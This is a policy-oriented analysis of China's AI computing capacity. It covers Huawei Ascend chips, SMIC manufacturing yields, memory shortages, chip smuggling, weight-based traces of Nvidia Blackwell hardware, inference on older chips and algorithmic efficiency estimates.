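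Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compare it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips.

| Property | CloudMatrix 384 compared with GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3 times as many (384 and 72) |
| Total 16-bit speed | Nearly double, at 300 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times |
| Power | 4.1 times |
| Power per unit of speed | 2.5 times |

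The total is about 780 teraFLOP/s per chip, less than a third of a Blackwell chip's speed and about four-fifths of an H100's. Huawei's results are consistent with this. Zuo and colleagues report that the system reads prompts at 6,688 tokens per second per chip, or 4.45 tokens per second for each teraFLOP/s. That implies an 8-bit speed of about 1,500 teraFLOP/s, or 750 at 16 bits.

Huawei gets the extra speed by using more electricity. A training run the size of GPT-4's would use roughly 30 gigawatt-hours, compared with 12 on B300s, because each operation takes 2.5 times the power. This is between the earlier estimates for the H200 and the A100. Patel and colleagues argue that the extra electricity use hardly matters in China, which has added a whole US grid's worth of generating capacity since about 2011.

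The links are expensive too. The system fills sixteen racks, twelve with chips and four with switches, so Huawei connects them with optical fibre instead of the copper cables Nvidia uses inside its rack. This takes 6,912 transceivers, eighteen per chip, to convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, the optical parts made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

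CloudMatrix's design in principle suits the training of mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek's engineers had to limit how many servers each token could reach because InfiniBand was slower than NVLink, whereas CloudMatrix can spread the experts over hundreds of processors on one fast network. But Zuo and colleagues measured how well the system runs DeepSeek-R1, which had already been trained, so their results do not show how well it trains a model or how often training runs on it fail.

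### Advanced chips from older factory tools

Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces 7-nanometre chips with older machines by printing a single layer in several passes. The extra passes take machine time, so the factory makes fewer wafers. Each pass must also line up precisely with the previous one, which creates more chances to spoil a wafer.

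The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple formula estimates it as

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal flaws per unit of area. Large AI chips suffer most because each one is more likely to contain a flaw. Take a die (a single piece of silicon) of 6.6 square centimetres, of which about 80 fit on a wafer. With 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, 52% of the dies work, or about 41 per wafer. With 0.2, only 27% work, or about 21, so each good die costs twice as much even if the wafer's price stays the same. These flaw rates are illustrations, since SMIC does not publish its own. Designers can also rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged parts.

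Large-scale production is possible even with a poor yield. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. A 910C contains two dies, so at 21 good dies per wafer, 600,000 of these chips would take about 57,000 wafers, slightly more than a month's capacity. SMIC also needs the same production lines for phone processors and other chips, but a government that gave AI chips priority could tolerate a high failure rate.

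Ascend chips in use are weak evidence of what SMIC can make, however. Patel and colleagues say that every 910B and 910C that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had examined by April 2025 contained dies from TSMC. Huawei had obtained them through another company, Sophgo, despite US restrictions meant to keep it from using TSMC's factories. Patel and colleagues put the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. A model trained on those chips shows that Huawei's design works, but not that SMIC can manufacture it.

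### Chinese output, the memory shortage and Huawei's roadmap

According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, the trade publication EE Times China reported in 2026 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs that year, twice as many as in 2025. The same report gave a planned total Ascend capacity of 1.6 million units, which may count dies instead of finished chips.

At 780 teraFLOP/s each, 600,000 910Cs equal about 470,000 H100s. Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone were more than four times that. Chinese production is therefore still small for a relative aim, but it is already large enough to matter for an absolute aim. At 40% utilisation, a ninety-day training run of GPT-4's size would take about 8,600 910Cs, or 1.4% of the year's planned output. A run of Grok 4's size would take about 206,000, or about a third of that output.

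Memory may restrict production more than silicon does. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calls HBM the bottleneck in Ascend production. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the United States restricted HBM exports, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks per chip. At that rate, the 2026 plan would use almost 5 million stacks, and earlier chips have already used some of the stockpile.

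At the time of that estimate, the Chinese memory maker CXMT was still about a year from producing HBM in reasonable volume. Patel and colleagues also allege that restricted memory was still reaching China inside other products, a trade that a control on chips alone would miss.

Huawei launched its next chip, the Ascend 950PR, in early 2026, mainly for inference. According to TrendForce, the 950DT, for training, is due by the end of the year, followed by the 960 and 970, each about twice as fast as the last. TrendForce also cites a Chinese firm's view that the 950PR is between the H100 and H200 in capability. That is hard to reconcile with the speed Huawei gave when it announced the 950 series in September 2025, 1 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, which is about half the speed of either Nvidia chip. If halving precision doubles speed, the 950 would be slower than the 910C at 16 bits, though it adds an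 8-bit format suited to training.

If the planned doublings happen, the 960 would match the H100's speed in late 2027, and the 970 would approach the B200's in late 2028. Each would arrive four or five years after its Nvidia counterpart.

Chinese demand for these chips depends partly on policy. The Indian Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong because Chinese regulators have withheld approval for large-scale imports. Those chips would provide more computing power than all of Huawei's planned 910C production for 2026.

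### What developers have trained on Ascend chips

The largest documented Ascend runs are Huawei's own. In 2025 its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. The run took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the six-operations rule, about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and half as much as GPT-4. The researchers reported utilisation of just over 50%. They then developed Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 39 billion of its 718 billion weights on each token, and reported 30% utilisation on about 6,000 chips.

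The drop from 50% to 30% suggests that the heavy traffic between experts is harder to handle on these clusters. At 30%, a ninety-day run of Grok 4's size would need about 274,000 910Cs instead of 206,000. Huawei sells the chips and had a strong incentive to make the runs succeed, so other companies may do worse. Still, the Pangu runs show that a well-supported team can train a large language model without Nvidia hardware.

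DeepSeek reportedly had less success with Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had tried to train its next model on them at the urging of Chinese authorities. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. Neither company has published a technical account, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chips, the links between them or the software caused the failure.

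The most likely causes are reliability and software. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* cites the engineer Yuchen Jin, who called reliability over long training runs a critical weakness of Chinese processors. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, has only some of the Nvidia version's features. The gap may be narrowing. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* quotes a Reuters report that Chinese companies plan to use the 950PR more widely because it works better with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

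Outside Huawei, the clearest success in training on domestic chips is a small image generator, GLM-Image. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, says it trained the model entirely on such chips. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, note that GLM-Image has 16 billion weights, probably between a tenth and a hundredth as many as Chinese companies' largest models. They read postings from six companies, not including Huawei. ByteDance, for example, wanted engineers for Nvidia's software in one post and favoured applicants who knew Ascend in another. Wu, Denain and Ho's best guess is that Chinese companies often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main training of large models. This remains an informed guess because job postings show which skills a company wants, not how many chips of each type it uses.

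Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a more ambitious claim by the food-delivery company Meituan, which says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on clusters of specialised AI chips it developed itself. If independent evidence confirmed this, it would be an important exception to the pattern Wu and colleagues describe.

### Tencent's model and the H20

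*Whack-a-Chip*, a paper by Gupta and colleagues, is mainly about reduced Nvidia chips. Its central case is Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese technology company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent states in its notes on the model that it was trained on H20s, which were legal to export to China at the time.

The researchers also looked for independent evidence in Tencent's published code. It uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips and a 16-bit format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation. It also enables direct memory access between servers, which Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. These features rule out AMD chips, the V100 and gaming cards, but they don't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or an H100. The H20 claim therefore depends on Tencent's own statement. The code a company publishes may also differ from the code it used for the main run.

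The claim is still plausible. Tencent describes a model that uses 52 billion weights per token and was trained on 7 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two-thirds of DeepSeek-V3's total. An H20 runs at about 148 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit, so at 40% utilisation about 4,700 H20s could finish the training in ninety days, and Nvidia sold about 1.5 million of them.

Gupta and colleagues overstate the H20's speed when they give it three-quarters of the H100's performance. Its arithmetic speed is about 15% of the H100's. The correct figure makes Tencent's result more impressive, but it also means the run needed more than six times as many chips as it would have with H100s. Hunyuan-Large shows that a run of moderate size is possible on many weak chips, and cost and power alone would not prevent a run at that scale. But the run is too small to support the paper's broader claim that software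 can defeat any threshold based on hardware.

### Missing disclosures and hidden chips

Most developers reveal even less than Tencent did. For *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation, papers and code of roughly 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of the models, and signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876. Z.ai was the only notable developer whose documentation disclosed training on Ascend.

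The method probably overstates Nvidia's share. It treats a mention of CUDA as strong evidence that a model was trained on Nvidia chips, but developers often include CUDA code so that other people can run a model, whatever they trained it on. When the evidence was weak, a language model made the classification. The sample also reflects popularity, so it includes many small models that provide little evidence about frontier training.

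Chinese developers have a further reason to keep quiet if they use restricted chips. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. Its sources said smugglers had moved them to China from data centres in other countries. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such an operation, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot AI had acquired servers with GB300s, another Blackwell product, and had used others in Thailand.

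Estimates of how many advanced chips have been smuggled into China conflict. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million entered through disguised routes in 2024 and 2025. If most were Hopper chips, that would exceed the roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents implied by Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of the world total. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* cites a different Epoch AI estimate, that more than $3 billion of chips were smuggled through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. At $25,000 each, that would buy about 120,000 Hopper chips. The second estimate covers only one route and a shorter period, but the difference is still too large to rely on either for what a Chinese developer had available.

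### Traces of Blackwell in published weights

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published a way to infer from a model's weights what hardware it was trained on. Kasanmascheff describes it in detail in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

Before training starts, software fills a model with seemingly random numbers. A generator produces them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, a widely used program for building models, divides this job among many parallel workers on the chip. The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has, and changing the number of workers changes where each number ends up. In DePue's simplified example, one worker among 48 fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same three numbers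 go to positions 1, 41 and 81.

The H100 and H200 have 132 processing units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, so each group leaves its own arrangement of starting numbers. Training overwrites most of these numbers, but some survive, for example in weights assigned to symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers. He then tested the matches on weights he had left out of the search.

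| Model | Developer | Nvidia chips that match | Test on a real Blackwell chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 445 of 469 rows of weights identical |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | All 13 surviving rows reproduced |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | None reported |
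| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful check because DeepSeek has said it trained the model on H800s, which leave the same arrangement as H100s. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian report on the study, says that an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in V3, while a B300 did not. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models with publicly known hardware that DePue tested, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

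AMD's MI300X chip can produce the Blackwell arrangements if its owner turns off about half of its 304 processing units. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash using 377 surviving values that Nvidia and AMD chips calculate slightly differently, of which 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's. He could not rule it out for the other five models but thinks it very unlikely. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that such AMD hardware is also restricted from export to China.

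The matches are strong evidence of which chip created the starting weights, but they don't prove that the model was trained on that chip, because a developer could use a different one for training. The weights also don't show where the chips were or who owned them, and a Chinese company may have rented them abroad. The six models represent fewer than six separate training runs, since Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1-Pro from Kimi K3. DePue found no trace in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and a developer that knows about the method could avoid leaving one.

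Independent checking has only begun. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results, but he does not name them. Soha reports that, two days after publication, no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips, and the public data covered only five sets of weights.

DePue also estimates how many chips the runs took, based on each model's size and amount of training text. The Russian report gives 4,500 Blackwells for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 for the five largest runs. The estimates assume that the runs used Blackwells, and their margins are wide. The range for V4-Flash is 250 to 4,500.

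These numbers are small enough that older chips could have done the work. At equal precision, a B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so Moonshot AI could have replaced 4,500 Blackwells with roughly 10,000 Hopper chips and finished in about the same time, though it would have paid more for power and networking. The traces suggest that these companies could get the newest chips and wanted them, but they do not show that older chips were inadequate.

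Other developers' models support that reading. Soha reports that the latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still carry Hopper traces. The same caution about starting weights applies. If the developers also trained these models on Hopper chips, several competitive Chinese models of 2026 came from hardware that a control on only the newest chips would not cover.

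### How far behind the resulting models are

The gaps are short when measured by ability. Open-weight models were about four months behind on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

Neither figure isolates the effect of hardware. Epoch AI compares models with published weights to models with unpublished ones, so its gap partly reflects which companies choose to publish and how long each waits before releasing a finished model. The institute's test comes closer to comparing countries, but the models also differ in their training data, methods and budgets. Some Chinese developers may have used the same Blackwell chips as their American competitors. Developers who are behind can also learn from the leaders' published work or train on the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation. A lag measured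 in one subject may not hold in another, and the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability when the best models are improving faster.

If Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model of 2026, was trained on 4,500 Blackwells for two to three months at 35% utilisation, as DePue assumes, the run used between about 2 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on the number format. That would be one to three times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI completed before March 2023. Such a model is about three years behind the frontier in training computation, although the best open-weight models are only months behind in ability. Better methods, borrowed knowledge and heavier use of computing at inference must account for much of the difference. Tighter limits on chips may therefore add much less to the lag in ability than to the gap in computing.

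## Estimating what older chips can do when they run finished models

Anyone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights can skip the training run. They need only enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to produce answers at a useful pace. Older chips lag less at running models than at training them, because running models depends more on memory bandwidth.

### What limits each stage

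Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates inference speed by assuming that each stage takes as long as the slower of two jobs, doing the arithmetic and moving the data. Its example is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with 1 trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 GB200s. Suppose 100 users each send an 8,000-token prompt and want 1,000 tokens back.

In the first stage, called prefill, the chips process the prompts, and their speed is limited by arithmetic. At the rack's theoretical speed, the arithmetic for the 100 prompts takes about 100 milliseconds, while moving the data takes about 1 millisecond. The chips also store intermediate results for every token in a cache so they don't have to process the same text again later.

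Memory speed limits the second stage, called decode, because the chips must read the weights and each user's cache for every token. Writing the 100 replies takes about 920 milliseconds of data movement but at most 50 milliseconds of arithmetic.

Operators can use the idle arithmetic for speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Older chips benefit less because they have less arithmetic to spare. Real systems also fall short of their datasheets. Epoch AI fitted its estimates to 111 test runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

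The next table shows what memory bandwidth costs on each chip generation, based on IFP's server rents and power figures. The V100 row uses the datasheet's bandwidth of 0.9 terabytes per second per chip, which is lower than IFP's figure.

| Server with eight chips | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Rent per hour | TB/s per dollar of hourly rent | TB/s per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 7.2 | $3.76 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
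| A100 | 16 | $11.00 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| H200 | 38.4 | $22.58 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| B200 | 64 | $35.40 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| B300 | 64 | $41.24 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

Renting a given amount of bandwidth costs roughly the same on any of these chips, although the oldest use about twice as much electricity to provide it. But for training, an A100 cluster costs about three times as much as an equally fast B300 cluster.

### Nvidia's claim of a thirtyfold advantage

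Nvidia's claim that the GB200 is 30 times better at inference than the H200 rests on single chips running a large mixture-of-experts model at high speed for each user. IFP reduces the figure in three steps:

- **Number format.** IFP halves the advantage to 15 to remove the mismatch between 4 and 8 bits, since few developers yet exploit Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic.
- **Networking.** Nvidia reports that the H200's utilisation falls by a factor of 3.5 when the model has to spread beyond one eight-chip server to 64 chips with slower links. Removing that penalty leaves an advantage of about 4.3.
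- **Price.** IFP divides by 2.5 because the H200 is cheaper, which leaves about 1.7.

IFP makes a larger networking adjustment for users who accept slow replies. In Nvidia's own results, the thirtyfold advantage falls to fivefold at four tokens per second. After the adjustments for format and price, the two chips offer equal value.

The networking step is debatable. Nvidia once marketed a switch that could join 256 Hopper chips over NVLink, but now lists it as supporting only eight. IFP suspects that Nvidia disabled the larger configuration in software and thinks a determined buyer might restore it. It cites a precedent from 2020, when Google joined sixteen A100s by linking two servers. IFP also argues that dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) and small mixture-of-experts models do not need such large networks.

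Dividing by 2.5 to adjust for price seems too generous to the H200. In IFP's own figures, renting a B200 server costs 1.6 times as much as renting an H200 server, and a B300 server costs 1.8 times as much. Rack systems may cost more per chip, but at those ratios Blackwell's advantage after adjusting for price would be 2.3 to 2.7 times instead of 1.7. IFP's cross-check has the same weakness because it also divides by 2.5, starting from an Nvidia test in which a B200 running at 8 bits without the large network was 4.3 times as fast as an H200.

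IFP's result is less favourable for large mixture-of-experts models served at commercial speeds, which it puts at 70 to more than 200 tokens per second per user. At those speeds, the H200 without a larger NVLink network costs 2.5 to 5 times as much for the same output. That range comes from conversations with industry experts rather than measurements, but companies serve many of the best models this way.

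### What later benchmarks found

Agents have since put older chips at a greater disadvantage. A coding agent may work through hundreds of exchanges, and its cache grows with each one. The chip must keep that cache in memory and read it for every new token, so memory capacity matters as well as bandwidth.

Epoch AI built an index for this kind of work. Its researcher Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that the index compares chips on memory and the links between them as well as on arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, each simulated request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this measure, a GB300 does the work of eight H200s. At Epoch AI's chip prices, using the B300's price for the GB300, a GB300 does between four and five times as much work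 per dollar as an H200, which is near the top of IFP's range for large models.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that capacity to run agents grew far faster than 8-bit computing, which rose 2.6-fold, and the index explains the difference. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied half the world's peak arithmetic but about 73% of its capacity to run agents. The 4.6-fold estimate has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, which reflects uncertainty about sales but not differences in software. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, since moving from the GB300 to Rubin should bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip.

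Direct tests show how much the result depends on the load. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan, Ibarra and their colleagues (2026) replayed recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When running DeepSeek V4 Pro for few users, the H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar. As the load rose, the H200 ran out of memory for caches and had to fetch them from the server's slower ordinary memory, which caused unreasonable delays. On Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, a B300 at 4 bits did 12 times as much work per dollar as an H100.

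Software accounts for some of the gap. Quilici and colleagues found that Hopper chips ran Kimi K3 poorly, partly because of its 2.8 trillion weights and partly because Nvidia and the developers of the serving software had not tuned it for Hopper. Someone who had only Hopper chips would have a strong reason to do that tuning.

The largest gap comes from a benchmark by the research firm Artificial Analysis, which measures how many coding agents a system can run at a set speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a 41-fold difference. At that rate, an eight-chip H200 server would run about eleven agents. The benchmark used DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose 1.6 trillion weights take up about 800 of that server's 1,128 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits each.

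Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) notes that Nvidia tuned the GB300 set-up while Artificial Analysis built the H200 one itself, and that the H200 may have more room to improve. Forkast describes the benchmark as a collaboration with Nvidia. Nvidia's marketing goes further, claiming up to 35 times lower cost per token than Hopper where users need fast replies, according to Bacudo's *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (2026).

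| Comparison | Workload | Newer chip's advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, GB200 and H200 | Many ordinary workloads | 1 to 1.7 times |
| IFP, Blackwell and H200 | Large mixture-of-experts models at commercial speeds | 2.5 to 5 times |
| Li, GB300 and H200 | Agents with very long contexts, modelled | About 4.7 times, calculated from chip prices |
| Quilici and colleagues, B300 and H100 | Coding agents on Qwen3.5 | 12 times |
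| Artificial Analysis, GB300 and H200 | Coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 24 times, calculated from chip prices |

IFP's estimate of near parity therefore holds for small models and light loads, but not for companies that serve large models to many agents at once. The light loads matter more for several of the dangers considered earlier, because a laboratory running a few dozen agents for its own use does not have to match a cloud company's cost per token.

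### The H20, with weak arithmetic and strong memory

A rule based on arithmetic speed can miss a good inference chip, such as the H20. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more memory bandwidth (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35) and more memory (96 gigabytes against 80).

In an earlier report on the H20, IFP puts it 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, which is the difference in their memory bandwidth. Whether the H20 keeps that lead depends on how many users it serves at once. With weights stored in 8 bits, each token takes about two operations for every byte the chip reads. The H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so on a dense model it can serve about 37 users at once before arithmetic slows it down. The H100 can do 591, enough for about 295 users. From about 44 users upward, the H100 is faster than the H20 because it does arithmetic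 faster.

Mixture-of-experts models suit the H20 better. Kimi K2.6 uses only about 3% of its weights for each token, so a batch needs more than 1,000 users before the average expert handles 37 of them. Reading long caches lowers that figure in practice.

The roughly 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold have a combined bandwidth of about 6 million terabytes per second. That is roughly 9% of the world total of 70 million that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives for March 2026, though the chips supply only about 1.5% of the world's arithmetic. Counting them in H100-equivalents would therefore miss most of what they can do.

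### Reinforcement learning uses inference to train

Inference has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. Software scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. IFP points out that developers can use the H20 for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training data.

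Generating a token takes two operations per weight and learning from it takes six, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic if the model learns from every attempt. It takes a larger share of the time because memory slows it down. Suppose, for illustration, that the chips reach 5% utilisation when they generate and 40% when they adjust the weights. Generation then takes (2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 ÷ 0.05 + 6 ÷ 0.4), or 73% of the chip time. A run that discards many attempts would spend even more of its time generating.

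In reinforcement learning, generating attempts and adjusting the model's weights can run on different hardware. Each attempt is independent, so the chips generating them only need to receive new weights now and then and send back text. A developer with few new chips could use them to adjust the weights and generate the attempts on H20s or A100s. Reinforcement learning still needs a capable model to start from, which ordinary training must produce.

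### How many copies 1,000 older chips can run

The number of copies depends on how much memory is left after loading the weights. Take 1,000 chips in 125 servers of eight, with one copy of Kimi K2.6 in each server. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- The weights take 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640, and the software needs 10% of that, so 76 gigabytes remain for caches.
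- Each conversation has an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply. Its cache averages 0.28 gigabytes, so about 250 conversations fit in a server.
- The chips achieve 65% of their arithmetic speed and 30% of their bandwidth, as in Epoch AI's tests, with the same 5-millisecond delay per token.
- The H100 and H20 calculate in 8 bits and the A100 in 16. The model uses 32 billion weights per token, and each server reads all its prompts before it writes any replies.

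At each step, an H100 server reads 500 gigabytes of weights and about 70 gigabytes of caches. Its eight chips together can read 26.8 terabytes per second in theory and about 8 in practice, so the step takes 71 milliseconds, or 76 with the delay. Each user receives about 13 tokens per second.

| 1,000 chips running Kimi K2.6 | H100 | A100 (80 GB) | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | 125 | 125 | 125 |
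| Conversations at once | 31,000 | 31,000 | 81,000 |
| Tokens per second in each reply | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| Time to read a server's prompts | 12 seconds | 79 seconds | 216 seconds |
| Time to write its replies | 76 seconds | 124 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Total output (tokens per second) | 354,000 | 154,000 | 278,000 |

The A100s can hold as many conversations at once as the H100s and produce a little under half as much text. The H20s can hold far more, but they process prompts slowly because their arithmetic throughput is low. The estimate leaves out speculative decoding, which would speed up text generation. It also leaves out some of the arithmetic on long texts, which would slow the A100 and H20 most.

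Longer contexts sharply reduce the number of agents the chips can run. An agent with 128,000 tokens in its cache needs about 4.2 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,000 H100s could run only about 2,250 such agents.

Sharing one copy of the model between two servers leaves much more memory for conversations, because the pair stores the weights only once. The same 1,000 H100s would hold 62 copies and about 137,000 of the shorter conversations, and could produce around a million tokens per second if the links between servers were fast enough. The sixteen H100s that the PLA's radar and infrared researchers requested would make one such pair, enough for about 2,200 of these conversations with a model far larger than the two they named.

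### When more copies matter

Running a model on more chips does not improve its weights, but the extra computing can improve an answer by letting the model reason for longer or try several times. If a task is far beyond the model's ability, it may still fail every time. Large numbers of chips matter most for high-volume work, such as reading intercepted messages or searching many programs for weaknesses, while one copy of a model may be enough to give dangerous biological advice.

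Defenders with newer chips can run more copies, and often better models. Epoch AI estimates that one rack of 72 GB200s produces about 400,000 tokens per second from Kimi K2.6, with each user getting at least 35. At that rate, about 190 GB200s would match the 1,000 H100s even in the better arrangement, although Epoch AI's figure includes speculative decoding. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon run worldwide on cheap models. The world's total memory bandwidth has also been growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed stock of old chips provides a shrinking share of it.

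However, much of that newer capacity is used to serve paying customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Defenders benefit from their lead only if they set chips aside to find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them. If an attacker needs to succeed only once to cause harm, running more copies of a model than the attacker does may not help at all.

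## Allowing for the fall in the computing a given capability needs

The computing needed to match GPT-4 falls every year as training methods and training text improve. The chip counts so far are based on the amount the original run used, but what a fixed stock of A100s can train depends on how fast the requirement falls.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure an improvement in training methods by the computing it saves. If a new method gets the same result as an old one with a third of the FLOP, it is three times as efficient. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, researchers need each model's training computation, capability and release date to estimate a yearly rate of improvement. Developers often keep the computation secret, and capability is hard to track over many years because models soon get nearly full marks on any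 one test.

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. The estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not later stages such as reinforcement learning. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. This assumption is false and could make the estimate too high or too low.

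Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem of outgrown tests by combining 38 of them into one scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k is how much capability extra computing adds, and b is the quality of the methods. Finding k requires models that differ in size but share the same methods and data. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Using that value, they calculated that b for the leading models rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

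That figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of about 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. Including statistical error, the range is from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. A low k produces a high rate because, if extra computing helps little, better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues do not know why k is so low for Llama 3.1, and they trust that result less.

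### Why estimates of catch-up are higher

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, published a much higher estimate in December 2025. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the computing needed to reach a given capability falls once a model has reached it. The paper takes a series of scores on an index of ten tests and, for each score, identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less computing than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly rate. The median across the scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold.

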